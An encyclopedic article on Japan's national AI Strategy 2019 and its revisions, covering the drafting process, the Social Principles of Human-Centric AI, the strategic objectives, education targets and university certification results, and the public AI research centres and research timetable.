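# Japan's AI Strategy 2019 and its revisions

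## Origins, principles and objectives of the strategy

AI Strategy 2019 is the Japanese government's national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). A council of ministers adopted it on 11 June 2019 with the subtitle "AI for Everyone: People, Industries, Regions and Governments". It covers education, research, the use of AI in industry and public services, data infrastructure, digital government, small firms and ethics. Most of the document consists of short entries that the government calls initiatives, each of which gives a single measure, its deadline and the ministry or ministries responsible. The government revised the plan in June 2021 and April 2022.

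The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (the Promotion Council) adopted the strategy. The Chief Cabinet Secretary, who coordinates policy across the ministries, chairs the council, and all the other ministers are members, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *New Structure for Deliberating on AI*. In 2019 the chair was Yoshihide Suga, who became prime minister a year later.

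### Society 5.0 and the plans of 2017 and 2018

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), the official English text of the plan, treats AI as a means to Society 5.0. The government introduced that term in its 2016 science and technology plan for a fifth kind of society, after those of hunting, farming, industry and information. In Society 5.0, connected sensors gather data from the physical world, AI analyses the data, and the results come back to people as services or to machines as instructions. Under the official definition, these systems should also produce economic growth and solve social problems, without gaps between regions, ages, genders or languages. The Cabinet Office's *On the Social Principles and AI Strategy 2019* (2019), a set of slides from April 2019, gives examples such as robots and self-driving cars that widen what elderly and disabled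 people can do.

Japan wanted an AI strategy partly because its population was ageing and shrinking and its infrastructure was wearing out. AI Strategy 2019 said that Japan would have to deal with these problems before other countries did. It conceded that technology alone would not be enough and that social institutions would also have to change.

Before AI Strategy 2019, the government's AI plan was the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy, which the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, set up in 2016, drew up with an Industrialization Roadmap in March 2017. Yuichiro Anzai, a former president of Keio University, chaired the council's June 2018 meeting, and the other members were mostly heads of national research institutes and university presidents (Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, 2018). The roadmap had four priority areas: productivity; health,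 medical care and long-term care; mobility; and information security. It set out three phases in which AI would spread within single fields, then across them, and finally join them into one system. In August 2018 the government added an action plan with a goal and a date for each measure, a format that AI Strategy 2019 kept.

The ministers' stated reason for adopting another plan ten months later was that Japan had fallen behind while companies in a few countries, "notably the US and China", competed for supremacy in the use of AI and big data and produced innovations that nobody had predicted from past trends. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy (Experts' Proposal): Overview* reported that the United States had about seven times as many papers as Japan submitted to a leading American AI conference in 2017, and about seven times as many university graduates with training in data analysis. The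 count of graduates dates from 2008, so it is poor evidence about 2019.

Alongside this admission, the strategy includes a more hopeful view. Some of the people consulted evidently believed that AI has so many possible uses that competition over data from factories, farms and hospitals had only just begun. The strategy follows this view by concentrating on industries that work with physical things. It leaves e-commerce and social networks, where the large American and Chinese companies were strongest, for "future study".

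### Drafting, September 2018 to June 2019

Ministers saw a first outline of the strategy at the Promotion Council's meeting on 28 September 2018 (Promotion Council, 2018). The Cabinet Office proposed, among many other things, making AI, mathematics and data science compulsory for undergraduates in every faculty within three years. An expert meeting led by Anzai then worked out the details. Anzai later told ministers that three people had been central to the writing: himself, Hiroaki Kitano (president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories) and Atsushi Shinjo (a professor at Keio University).

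The experts' outline is dated 15 March 2019. On 29 March, Anzai presented the proposal to the Promotion Council (2019) and stressed that it was more than a collection of the ministries' existing measures. The ministers adopted the accompanying ethical principles, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Social Principles), but not yet the strategy. Suga told Takuya Hirai, the minister for science and technology policy, to produce a government version by the summer.

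The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (2019), which the prime minister chairs, then discussed the education part during a 28-minute meeting on 18 April. The mathematician Motoko Kotani warned that drilling pupils in the latest techniques would give them knowledge that soon went out of date, and argued for teaching mathematical thinking instead. Hiromichi Shinohara, chairman of the telecoms company NTT, wanted schools to teach reading comprehension and logic alongside AI. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe closed by asking for a strategy centred on education reform, with firm numerical targets. He also promised financial incentives for universities that added AI to their curricula or entrance examinations.

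Suga again chaired the Promotion Council (2019) when it met on 11 June, from 8:21 to 8:37 a.m. Sixteen minutes was too short for drafting, so the bargaining must have happened earlier. Comparing the March outline with the June text gives some idea of it.

Most of the measures in the March outline, the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy (Experts' Proposal)* (2019), also appear in the June version. The outline gives a year for nearly every measure but names no ministries. The June version names the ministries for each measure and uses fiscal years, which in Japan run from April to March. The outline also left some figures blank, including the target for retraining working adults and the number of places for new transport services. Officials later set the retraining target at about a million people a year. Some dates were pushed back. Standard AI services for local governments moved from 2019 to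 fiscal 2020, and better weather observation and forecasting moved from 2022 to fiscal 2030, though by then the weather measure included putting the technology into use as well as developing it.

Unlike the March outline, the June text includes Abe's incentives, several measures that steer university subsidies towards AI teaching.

The opening of the document changed more than the body. The outline begins with three kinds of society (one that respects people, one that is sustainable, and one that is diverse) and has no strategic objectives, the top-level aims under which the final plan groups everything else. Within a fortnight of the outline, on 29 March, Hirai (2019) showed ministers all four objectives in *AI Strategy (Experts' Proposal) and Draft Social Principles*. Research also moved up from behind the sector programmes to a place beside education, and digital government grew from a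 subsection into a full section.

### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

The Social Principles were drafted separately from the strategy, but some of the same people were involved. A review council discussed them in eight sessions during 2018, and Maruyama applied quantitative text analysis to the minutes in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*. In February 2019 Anzai's group created a successor, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, to prepare principles that the strategy would reflect. The AI strategy expert meeting's *Establishment of the Council for Social Principles* (2019) lists Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo as chair and Kitano as vice-chair. Kitano therefore contributed to both documents, while also leading a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, the main business federation.

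At the March meeting, Toshimitsu Motegi, the minister for economic revitalisation, criticised the title, suggesting that people should be the "subject" of an AI society rather than its "centre". Hirai answered that the drafters had been thinking of the English phrase "human-centric" and then needed a Japanese expression for it.

The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI started from three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool, without depending on it too heavily or using it to control others' behaviour. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers social disparities as well as climate change and the environment. Seven principles follow from these values. The summaries below draw on the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2019: Overview and Progress* (2019).

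| Principle | Content in brief |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI extends human abilities; people make the final decision about its use |
| Education and literacy | Everyone has equal access to education that builds literacy |
| Privacy protection | The use of personal data must not infringe freedom, dignity or equality |
| Ensuring security | Society balances convenience against risk and stays safe and sustainable |
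| Fair competition | No one may exploit a dominant position to collect data unfairly or infringe sovereignty |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjust discrimination; suitable explanations; open dialogue about the use of AI |
| Innovation | Better conditions for the use of data; reform of rules that stand in the way |

The seven principles are addressed to society at large, especially lawmakers and administrators. The council foresaw a second tier of "R&D and Utilization Principles" for developers and companies. Under the March outline, private firms were expected to write these themselves. The seven principles leave some hard questions open. Under the human-centric principle, for instance, those who develop, supply and use an AI system share responsibility for the consequences "depending on the nature of the problem", which gives a court or an injured person very little guidance.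 The seventh principle can also conflict with some of the others, since a rule that hinders innovation may also protect privacy.

The strategy's opening chapter repeats the three values and combines them in the phrase "sustainable society that incorporates diversity", which is also the goal of one strategic objective. The strategy turns the seven principles mostly into work for teachers and engineers. The education principle corresponds to the courses for schools and universities. Privacy, fairness and transparency appear in the research tables, which gave ministries until fiscal 2025 to develop privacy protection technology, methods to remove broad biases from data and algorithms, and ways to explain the results of deep learning. *AI Strategy 2019 (Draft): Overview* (Hirai, 2019) illustrates the bias problem with a recruitment system that learns from past hires, most of them men, and then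 makes unsuitable decisions about new applicants.

The strategy was also commercially motivated. The Promotion Council's Japanese text, *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), states that trustworthy, high-quality AI was important both as an expression of the Social Principles and as a source of competitive advantage.

### The ethics chapter and the international principles

AI Strategy 2019 has a one-page chapter on ethics with two initiatives. The first, assigned to the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat and four ministries, was to spread the seven principles in Japan and make them take root by fiscal 2020. The strategy does not define "taking root", so nobody could show whether the ministries had succeeded. The second, for which the foreign ministry and the Personal Information Protection Commission were also responsible, was to build a multilateral framework based on the principles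 by fiscal 2021. This framework was to include protection against "ethics dumping", the practice of conducting unethical research in countries with loose rules.

Much of the international work was under way before the ministers approved the plan. Hirai had said in March that Japan would take the Social Principles to the G20, the group of large economies that it chaired that year, and lead the debate there. In May 2019 the ministerial council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its own recommendation on AI. *Japan*, a law firm's regulation tracker, reports that the OECD's 36 members and partner countries such as Argentina and Brazil signed up. In June the G20's trade and digital economy ministers agreed on "human-centric" AI principles, with content taken from the OECD text. The strategy's last chapter lists a G20 agreement on AI ethics as a task for fiscal 2019,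 and that task was largely done by 11 June.

It is hard to say how much of this was Japan's doing. As G20 chair, Japan could set the agenda, and "human-centric" was the Japanese drafters' word. But the European Union had published its guidelines in April, and Canada and Singapore were doing similar work.

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum that began work in June 2020 with Japan as a founding member. Japan became its chair in November 2022, about eight months after the deadline for the multilateral framework. The partnership is based on the OECD recommendation rather than the Social Principles.

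### Four strategic objectives

The plan of 2019 has four strategic objectives; a later revision added a fifth, on pandemics and disasters.

1. Japan should have, in proportion to its population, the world's best supply of people with the skills that the AI era needs, and should attract such people from abroad.
2. Japan should become a frontrunner in applying AI to "real-world industry" and so strengthen its industrial competitiveness.
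3. Japan should establish a set of technologies for a sustainable and diverse society, together with the mechanisms to operate them.
4. Japan should lead in building international networks for AI research, education and social infrastructure.

The first objective covers people ranging from frontier researchers to staff who can put AI to work in a small business. In the second, "real-world industry" means fields such as medicine, farming, materials, logistics and manufacturing equipment, where value arises only through contact with people, nature or hardware, and where much of the useful information had never been collected systematically. The third concerns women, foreigners, elderly people and others whom the drafters wanted to take a full part in society. Under the fourth, the government looked beyond North America and Europe to Southeast Asia, India, the Middle East and Africa, and planned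 to invite about 100 leading AI researchers to Japan each year.

None of the four objectives contains a number, and the strategy does not define "frontrunner". The strategy sets numerical targets one level below the objectives, especially in education, and many of these could be met without achieving the objective they support.

The only calculation at this level concerns productivity, which AI Strategy 2019 offered as a possible measure of competitiveness. In 2017 an hour of work produced $47.5 of output in Japan, against $72.0 in the United States, $69.8 in Germany and $67.8 in France, at purchasing power parity (exchange rates that adjust for price levels). The strategy stated that Japan would need nominal productivity growth of over 6% a year to reach the level of those countries in about ten years.

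That is more than the figures for 2017 seem to require. If Japan had only to reach the American level of 2017 in ten years, the necessary growth rate would be

(72.0 ÷ 47.5)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.042,

or about 4.2% a year. For the German level it would be 3.9%, and for the French 3.6%. The explanation is in the Japanese text, where the goal is the level of the other countries "at that time", that is, ten years on. The English translation lacks those words. The others, in short, keep growing. At 6% a year Japan's $47.5 becomes about $85 after ten years, and the United States gets to $85 by growing at about 1.7% a year. If the Americans manage 2%, Japan needs 6.3%. The drafters did not print the growth rate they assumed for the others, but something close to 2% fits their "over 6%".

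Growth on that scale would raise output per hour by about 80% in a decade. The drafters concluded that Japan needed "a very bold change in industrial structure" and that policies other than AI would have to contribute. They gave the figure as a reference point, and no ministry was responsible for reaching it.

### Who does what, and with what force

The plan divides the work between the state and private companies. The state is responsible for strategy, removing legal and policy obstacles, training, basic research, shared infrastructure, and the rules of ethics and governance at home and abroad. It also leads on social implementation (the Japanese policy term for putting a technology to use in industry, public services and daily life) where the nation's survival or a change in the structure of society is at stake. Companies have the main role in industry, and the plan calls for them to comply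 with the Social Principles, pay talented people at internationally competitive rates and cooperate with partners abroad.

AI Strategy 2019 is a decision of the Promotion Council, not a statute or a formal Cabinet decision. According to the Cabinet Office's *Follow-up to AI Strategy 2019 (Draft)* (2020), the Cabinet formally approved a broader document, the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2019, ten days later, on 21 June, and that document lists AI alongside biotechnology and quantum technology as a basic technology for all of science. A council decision can direct ministries because their ministers sit on the council, but it creates no duties for companies, universities or cities, and the plan contains no penalties.

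The government carries out the plan through lists of initiatives, each with a deadline and the ministries responsible. Where several ministries share an initiative, an underline marks the one in charge. Most of the deadlines fall between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2025, but the research tables extend to fiscal 2050, the date set for a computer architecture modelled on the brain. Anzai's expert meeting was responsible for following up on progress and reviewing the plan when necessary. A ministry that missed a deadline could expect little more than awkward questions at a review.

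The plan has no total budget, although the Cabinet Office's own overview of foreign strategies lists €1.5 billion for France up to 2022, €3 billion for Germany up to 2025 and about £1 billion of public and private money for the United Kingdom. Japanese ministries had to fund their initiatives from the ordinary annual budget, which makes it difficult to work out what the strategy cost or whether its resources matched its aims.

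In April 2020, the Japan Association of New Economy's *Policy Proposals for AI Implementation* (2020) credited the strategy with high ideals and large goals but called for an update that would change how companies invest and how individuals behave. It asked for new laws on AI and data, incentives for firms to train staff, and a target for the size of the AI industry, suggesting a figure on the order of 100 trillion yen.

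## The education targets and their results

The most exact targets in AI Strategy 2019 are for education. The strategy says that everyone will need some mathematics, data science and AI, as earlier generations needed "reading, writing, abacus". The Promotion Council set the yearly targets, which were to be reached by 2025.

| Group | People a year | What they should gain |
|---|---|---|
| High school graduates | All, about 1 million | The science, mathematics and information basics behind data science and AI; practice in finding and solving problems |
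| University and technical college graduates | All, about 500,000 | Introductory competence in mathematics, data science and AI, as part of the curriculum |
| Graduates with applied skills | About 250,000 | The ability to apply these subjects in their own field |
| Experts | About 2,000, of whom 100 top class | The ability to create innovations with data science and AI at world level |
| Working adults | About 1 million | Basic information knowledge and practical skills in data science and AI |

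Technical colleges are five-year colleges that students enter at about 15. The groups overlap, since the 250,000 graduates with applied skills are half of the 500,000. The drafters set no headcount target for younger pupils. They wanted Japan to keep its world-leading share of high performers in mathematics and science, and to raise pupils' interest in both subjects, which was low by international standards.

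The strategy also sets a target of a million people a year who can use AI on regional problems. It does not show how this number was calculated, and it is unclear how these people differ from the million retrained workers.

The terms "introductory" and "applied" had no precise meaning until a consortium of universities published model curricula in 2020 and 2021. The education ministry explained the requirements to universities at a briefing in April 2026. At the introductory level, which the ministry calls literacy, students learn how AI is changing society, what kinds of data exist and how industries use them. They also study the limits of AI, including privacy, data ethics and the Social Principles, and practise reading, explaining and handling real data. Programming, algorithms and the underlying statistics are optional, so a student can finish without writing any code.

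The applied level is much harder. Courses cover statistics, linear algebra, calculus, algorithms and basic programming, then machine learning and deep learning. They also include practical work on a real problem. A revision in February 2024 added generative AI. *2025 Certified Mathematics, Data Science and AI Programmes* (Obunsha Educational Information Center, 2025) states that graduates should be able to interpret data, apply the findings in practice and see where AI would help in their own field.

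### Where the numbers came from

The retraining target starts from Japan's workforce of about 60 million. The drafters wanted a quarter of these people, 15 million, to have basic literacy within ten years. New graduates would supply 5 million of them, at 500,000 a year, and retraining had to supply the rest:

(60 million × 0.25 − 5 million) ÷ 10 = 1 million a year.

The strategy gives no reason for choosing a quarter. The calculation also counts every graduate as trained from the first year of the decade, although the drafters did not expect universities to train every student until 2025.

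For applied skills, the drafters took all the students in science, engineering, agriculture, medicine and dentistry, about 160,000 in each year group, and added 30% of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences. That comes to

160,000 + 0.3 × 370,000 = 271,000,

which is some 20,000 more than the target of 250,000. The footnote says only that they set the goal "bearing in mind" these figures. It does not explain the 30% either.

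The expert targets have the weakest basis. The target of 2,000 experts a year is based on the number of Japanese companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen, about 6,000, and the target of 100 top-class experts a year is based on the number of industries, about 500. At those rates, each large company could hire one new expert every three years, and each industry could have one new top-class expert every five years. Nobody seems to have asked the companies how many experts they wanted. Because companies are counted by capital alone, a bank and a cement maker of equal size are treated as needing the same number of experts, and small AI firms are left out.

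After the 2019 targets were set, the economy ministry projected that in 2040 Japan will need 7.82 million people who can use AI and robots but will have only 4.43 million, alongside a surplus of 4.37 million office workers. The education ministry showed these projections to universities in 2026. They support the general direction of the 2019 targets, but the government could not have used them to decide how large the targets should be.

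### Information I and the schools

The main measure for high schools was Information I, a subject that covers information and society, law and security, design, programming and the use of data. It became compulsory in FY2022. The ministries were to prepare training materials for its teachers in advance and to adjust the IT Passport, a national exam in basic IT knowledge, so that its questions matched the subject.

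AI Strategy 2019 also called for a study of adding Information I to the standard university entrance test from FY2024, possibly on computers, and for larger subsidies to private universities that included it in their own entrance examinations. The Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2021* (2021) told the education ministry to decide on the standard test by the end of FY2021. The Cabinet Office's *Progress of "AI Strategy 2022"* (2023) listed the test as planned, and candidates first sat the Information I test in January 2025.

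An examination gives schools a strong reason to take a subject seriously, but it works much less well as a measure of the target. The strategy's target was basic knowledge for all of the roughly one million people who leave high school each year, and only university applicants sit the test. The results therefore exclude teenagers who go straight to work, for whom Information I may be the last formal teaching about data.

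Schools also needed people to teach the subject. The strategy called for flexible use of the licensing rules to bring in doctoral students, engineers and data scientists. Its targets were at least one IT specialist per high school by FY2024 and one for every four primary and lower secondary schools by FY2022. The June 2020 review found that Japan still had to secure good teachers across the country. In June 2021, less than a year before Information I became compulsory, the Promotion Council was still asking ministries to plan national support for training specialist teachers and finding outside staff. It also wanted urgent action on high school teachers in general.

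Teachers had little guidance on how the stages of schooling fit together. Staff at a Hyogo prefectural training centre pointed out that the government expected every pupil to reach literacy level, yet nobody had drawn up a systematic model curriculum for primary, lower secondary and high schools. Universities had had one since 2020, and the Hyogo group began compiling its own table linking school lessons to the university courses.

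#### A device for every pupil

The 2019 strategy set a cautious goal for school equipment. Ministries were to draw up a roadmap for each pupil to "ultimately" have a device, perhaps a low-priced PC or the pupil's own. The government soon went much further with the GIGA School programme, which aimed to give every primary and lower secondary pupil a device. The government brought the programme forward when the pandemic closed schools, and the June 2020 review called this a major achievement. A year later, distribution was almost on schedule, but high schools were behind and ministers had not yet decided who would pay to replace the first devices when they wore out.

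Teachers have used the devices less than the government hoped. According to figures the education ministry published in September 2024, 40.2% of primary schools and 34.1% of lower secondary schools had pupils use the devices at least three times a week to exchange ideas with each other. The target is 80% by FY2026. About 75% of teachers used information technology in lessons, against a target of 100% for FY2025.

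The Cabinet Office's *Progress and Evaluation Table 2025* (2025) reports that in PISA 2022, an international test of 15-year-olds, Japan came first among OECD members in mathematics and science and second in reading. In TIMSS 2023, another international study, its lower secondary pupils came fourth in mathematics and third in science, and its primary pupils came fifth in mathematics and sixth in science. These results suggest that Japan has kept its strong position, but they provide little evidence about AI skills. They also rank average scores, while the strategy's target concerned the share of high performers, and Japan did well in such tests long before 2019.

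### Government certification of university courses

The government's main tool for universities was a certification system. Universities and technical colleges could apply for approval of programmes in mathematics, data science and AI that count towards graduation. Applications for the literacy level opened in March 2021, and the applied level followed in 2022. The government provided the incentives Abe had promised through operating grants and private school subsidies.

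An institution applies in spring with its syllabuses, enrolment figures and a self-assessment. A committee then reviews the application, and the minister announces the results in August. In 2026 the committee had three professors, two members from companies and one from a public IT agency. A certificate lasts five years, and a renewal lasts three. Literacy programmes must be open to students of every faculty, and students from more than one faculty, including the humanities or social sciences, must have taken them. The education ministry's listed conditions include a record of enrolment but no minimum share of students.

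The rules allow a literacy programme to consist of a single course. Of the 46 literacy programmes that the education ministry newly certified in August 2026, 30 require two credits or fewer, including four that require only one. A four-year degree requires at least 124. Applied programmes in the same announcement range from two credits at one university to 32 in a faculty of information science, so two students with the same level of certificate may have done very different amounts of work.

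The certification system was not very selective in its early years. Obunsha's *2022 Certified Mathematics, Data Science and AI Programmes* (2022) found that every programme that applied that year was certified, at both levels. This could mean that universities prepared well, since the rules were public and a model curriculum existed, but it still makes the certificate poor evidence of quality. The ministry gave a separate "Plus" label to outstanding programmes. Kashima (2022), in *Creating New Value through the Certification System*, highlighted the literacy-level condition that a programme have a way to get at least 50% of all students to take it. Eleven of the first 78 programmes had the label. The ministry stopped awarding it at literacy level in 2026.

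#### Places

Universities took up the scheme quickly. It had 78 literacy programmes in 2021 and 217 in 2022, along with the first 68 applied programmes. The ministry's figures for August 2024, 2025 and 2026 also include the number of students in each year group who could take a certified programme.

| Date | Literacy programmes | Students with access | Applied programmes | Students with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
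| August 2024 | 494 | about 500,000 | 243 | about 190,000 |
| August 2025 | 592 | about 550,000 | 366 | about 250,000 |
| August 2026 | 655 | about 610,000 | 421 | about 290,000 |
| Target for FY2025 | – | 500,000 | – | 250,000 |

The education ministry announced in April 2026 that it had achieved both the literacy target and the applied target, specifying that it was counting the people universities had the capacity to train. On this measure, the literacy target was met a year early and the applied target on time.

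The 2019 target was more demanding in two ways. It was for students to acquire the skills, and it covered all students. In August 2026, 653 of the 1,147 universities, junior colleges and technical colleges that the ministry had counted in April had a certified literacy programme. The other 43% or so had none, although some of them may teach the subject without a certificate. If 610,000 students a year have access at little more than half of the institutions, "all students" must mean well over 500,000. The ministry has passed the 500,000 in the target without yet reaching all students.

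#### Completions

The ministry asks certified institutions every year how many students enrolled and how many finished, but it measures progress towards the targets by the number of student places. Reports from individual universities show how much the number of places can differ from the number of students who enrol or finish.

At Okayama University, 2,278 students enrolled in the literacy programme in FY2024 and 2,261 completed it. The university admits 2,222 students a year, so practically everyone takes the programme and passes. The University of Fukui's *2024 Self-Assessment* (2025) reports 3,435 eligible students at literacy level and 408 completions. The first figure seems to include all years of study, which would mean that each year group has about 860 students and a little under half of them finish. Fukui's engineering faculty had 2,373 students eligible for its applied programme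 but no completions that year, perhaps because they had not yet reached the later courses.

Completions in Niigata University's largest data science programme fell from 2,033 in FY2023 to 1,682 in FY2025, with especially steep drops in the humanities and economics. Of the university's other two programmes, one had 109 completions and the other had one.

At Kyoto Sangyo University, where 87% of students belong to humanities and social science faculties, the applied level becomes difficult at the practical stage. The online lecture course drew 1,235 students in spring and 1,014 in autumn, but the certificate also requires passing the literacy course and one of two practical courses. The easier practical course, designed for students outside the sciences, had 29 students. The advanced one had 152, of whom 131 came from the science faculty, where it is compulsory. Fewer than 200 students a year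 could therefore complete the programme.

Four universities are too few for a national estimate, but their figures suggest that completions nearly match available places when almost every student takes a short literacy programme. They also suggest that completions can fall far short of places at the applied level.

#### Skills

There is even less evidence about what students learned. Kyoto Sangyo University's report on its literacy course is unusual in giving quiz results. The course has 1,000 places but accepted 1,527 students in one term and 2,370 in the next, all online. Average marks were about 4.5 out of 6, and the university concluded that students had understood every session well, including one in which the average was 3.4. The report prints the same fifteen averages for both terms but different overall means, which looks like a copying error. In the applied lecture course, the lowest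 session averages were 2.6 and 2.1 out of 6. Such quizzes show whether students followed the lectures, but not whether they can use data at work years later.

Universities may also lack enough qualified teachers. According to a consortium that trains statistics experts, the number of universities with data science faculties or departments grew from four in 2020 to 40 in 2025. The consortium reports a marked shortage of specialist teachers of statistics, the foundation of the subject, and warns that at the current pace supply will not keep up with the use of AI. It was presenting its own training project for 2026 to 2030, so it had an interest in making the shortage look serious. Its claim is still credible, because the number of universities with these programs rose tenfold in less time than it takes to train a university teacher.

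The ministry has responded by shifting its focus from expansion to quality. At the April 2026 briefing, it said that the consortium of universities behind the model curricula would now concentrate on better teaching. Programmes that seek renewal must follow the 2024 curriculum and show their results so far. For the Plus label, which remains at the applied level, the committee now considers whether universities improve their courses in response to graduates and employers. It is too early to tell how strict the renewals will be. The education ministry (2026) listed 77 literacy programmes with new three-year certificates in April and renewed one more in August. The total matches the 78 programmes certified in 2021, so apparently none of the first group lost its certificate.

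The 2019 targets remain in force. The applied-level rules, which the ministry revised in March 2026, still cite AI Strategy 2019 and its target of 250,000 graduates as the reason for the system.

### Experts and working adults

To supply AI experts, AI Strategy 2019 relied on new graduate programmes, research internships, an AI division in an existing scheme for gifted programmers, and the recruitment of researchers from abroad. The results are hard to judge, as one later programme shows. Since FY2022 the education ministry has paid graduate schools, mainly in the humanities and social sciences, to combine their subjects with data science or computer science, at a cost of 410 million yen in FY2026. In 2026 the ministry chose the programme for a public review by outside experts because its measures of success needed checking. The programme counted the number of courses universities had set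 up as a short-term outcome. The issues paper asked whether the indicators were suitable and called for stronger checks of the programme's effects.

Another scheme, which began in 2023, funds universities for up to ten years to open or enlarge science and information departments. By Obunsha's count in February 2026, the universities chosen so far planned to add about 22,000 places by 2030, though some had since abandoned their projects. These places should increase the number of students who could become experts, but they don't show that Japan trains 2,000 experts a year.

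Of the education targets, retraining has the least evidence of results. AI Strategy 2019 set a headline target of educating a million workers a year, but the specific objective was only to offer them "the opportunity" to learn. Ministries were to expand vocational training, open university courses to adults, certify online courses and persuade employers to consider the results when hiring. The June 2020 review judged that many of the measures meant for all students or all citizens had been too small, even though most education initiatives due that year were on schedule. It called for more effort to make retraining valued in the job market, and its education chapter gives no figure for adults trained.

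The 2021 revision kept the target of a million and repeated that adult education needed strengthening. It added a trial of AI training for national civil servants, intended to cover all of them within about three years. The government later adopted a broader goal of 2.3 million people with digital skills over the five years to the end of FY2026. Students on applied-level university programmes count towards that goal, so progress towards it does not show how many people already in work have retrained.

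## Research centres and the five priority sectors

Alongside its education targets, AI Strategy 2019 set out to reorganise public AI research and bring AI into use in five priority sectors. Graduates with AI skills need laboratories and employers that can use those skills.

### The core centres and the AI Japan R&D Network

In 2019 the Promotion Council acknowledged that Japan had begun to lag noticeably in fundamental AI research. It also said the country was slow to exploit large data sets and computing power, and late in bringing AI into manufacturing, medicine and transport. The Council put part of the blame on how research was organised. Basic, general-purpose and applied research had developed separately, in institutes that were often good at their own work but rarely worked together.

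The ministers divided the work among the AI centres of three national institutes, known as the core centres. RIKEN, a large institute for basic science, would concentrate on theory and new fundamental techniques. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) would work on language, translation, speech and models of the brain. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) would bring research into industry. The three already had similar roles. AIRC, the AI centre at AIST, reports joint research with more than 40 companies.

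A steering committee under Hiroaki Kitano, one of the strategy's main drafters, supervised the centres. From December 2019 the centres followed an action plan, and their staff met officials from four government bodies about every two weeks. By spring 2021 AIST had set up three new research teams, but the committee had only agreed to look for better ways to manage the centres.

The AI Japan R&D Network was to link the core centres with universities and other public institutes, and under the strategy AIST would coordinate the direction of research across it. The education ministry says the network's purpose is to bring together Japan's expertise and stimulate AI research (MEXT, 2024). The network launched in December 2019 was more modest than planned, and its secretariat at AIST described it as a "loose" alliance for publishing information and exchanging views. Kitano was again the chair. Membership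 was free, and the application leaflet listed publicity, contacts with foreign institutes and news of government funding as benefits, but no research money.

By March 2021 the network had 115 members: the three core centres, 109 ordinary members and three special members. According to the Promotion Council's 2021 progress tables, the network had opened a website and published 253 items in Japanese and 117 in English. It had also surveyed researchers and managers about their working conditions, identified about 30 problems from 176 replies, and found solutions to 11 of them by December 2020. During the pandemic it published a catalogue of 73 AI projects on COVID-19 from 24 institutions. A symposium with French and German partners had a total attendance of 455.

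No foreign institution had joined, although AI Strategy 2019 had set this as a task for FY2020, and the council acknowledged that the network provided too little information to researchers abroad. The network mainly shared information and brought its members together. Its stated tasks gave it no control over their research or budgets, so it could do little about the scattered research that the strategy had criticised.

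The network still seems to exist. NICT's website lists it as a current organisation, and the entry for it in the OECD's policy database, *AI Japan R&D Network*, has a start date of 2019 and no end date. Neither source shows how active the network is now.

Computing power improved more visibly. AIST doubled the capacity of ABCI, its supercomputer for AI, by the end of FY2020. More than 360 research projects used the machine that year, and companies could use it too.

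### Four research programmes

The drafters sorted AI research into four programmes.

- **Core AI** covers basic theory, chips and computer architecture, trustworthy AI, and the components from which engineers build larger systems.
- **AI for real-world industry** deals with data that are inaccurate, incomplete or scarce, and with AI that has to work together with sensors and robots.
- **AI for inclusion** aims at technology for people with diverse needs.
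- **Open-ended research** has no restrictions on content.

The first three follow a plan based on forecasts of technology and of Japan's needs. AI Strategy 2019 included the fourth because many disruptive innovations had come from fields that nobody had made a priority. It also reserved part of the industry and inclusion programmes for researchers' own ideas, and called for the programmes to recruit and operate in English, since Japan would need foreign researchers.

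The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded young researchers to run their own open-ended projects. By March 2021 it had supported 173 projects, each with an adviser, under two schemes open even to master's students, and 196 smaller projects by junior members of larger teams. In core AI, the Cabinet Office's *Progress of "AI Strategy 2019" and Its Revision* (2021) highlighted mathematical proofs about why deep learning works and a method based on quantum physics for predicting the properties of unknown compounds.

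The inclusion programme had a weaker start. The strategy acknowledged that "inclusion technology" was not an established concept and described it as a collection of technologies for different needs. An expert council then chose two case studies, foreigners and regional communities, which led to guidelines for local governments on buying translation systems and a list of six ways to use data on people's movements. These may be useful, but they fall well short of the new "technology system" that the strategy had called for. The health and communications ministries were also supposed to define inclusion technology for medicine and long-term care by FY2020, but the Promotion Council marked that task as unfinished.

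#### Trusted Quality AI

In the strategy, "Trusted Quality AI" meant the technology and working methods needed to build high-quality, dependable AI. It included the work on privacy, bias and explanation that reflected the Social Principles, as well as quality assurance, which was also due in FY2025. In quality assurance, engineers define an AI system's purpose and then test how well it works within that scope, especially for high-risk uses.

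Quality assurance produced the most tangible results. AIST published guidelines on managing the quality of machine learning in June 2020. In November it released the first version of a test environment, with tools for measuring and improving the qualities that the guidelines describe. Japan also proposed international standards on data quality and the life cycle of AI systems, and work on them began. The progress tables do not show how many companies followed the guidelines.

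Similar work now goes on under the heading of AI safety. AISI Japan's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists AIST projects on standards and on evaluating AI, both in general and in particular fields. The National Institute of Informatics is preparing data to test the safety of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

### The research timetable

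An appendix to the strategy sets target years for most items of core research. Four of these targets show how well the strategy anticipated the pace of AI progress.

| Item | Deadline | Reported progress in Japan | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the results of deep learning | FY2025 | Work in separate fields by 2023 | Researchers still cannot fully explain how large models reach their answers |
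| Practical simultaneous interpretation | FY2025 | Tests of component technologies by 2023 | Live speech translation is a common consumer product |
| Question answering and hypothesis generation from large amounts of text | FY2030 | A public question-answering service by 2021 | Routine for general-purpose models |
| Spoken dialogue that gives people new ideas | FY2030 | An open-source dialogue platform by 2021 | Routine for general-purpose models |

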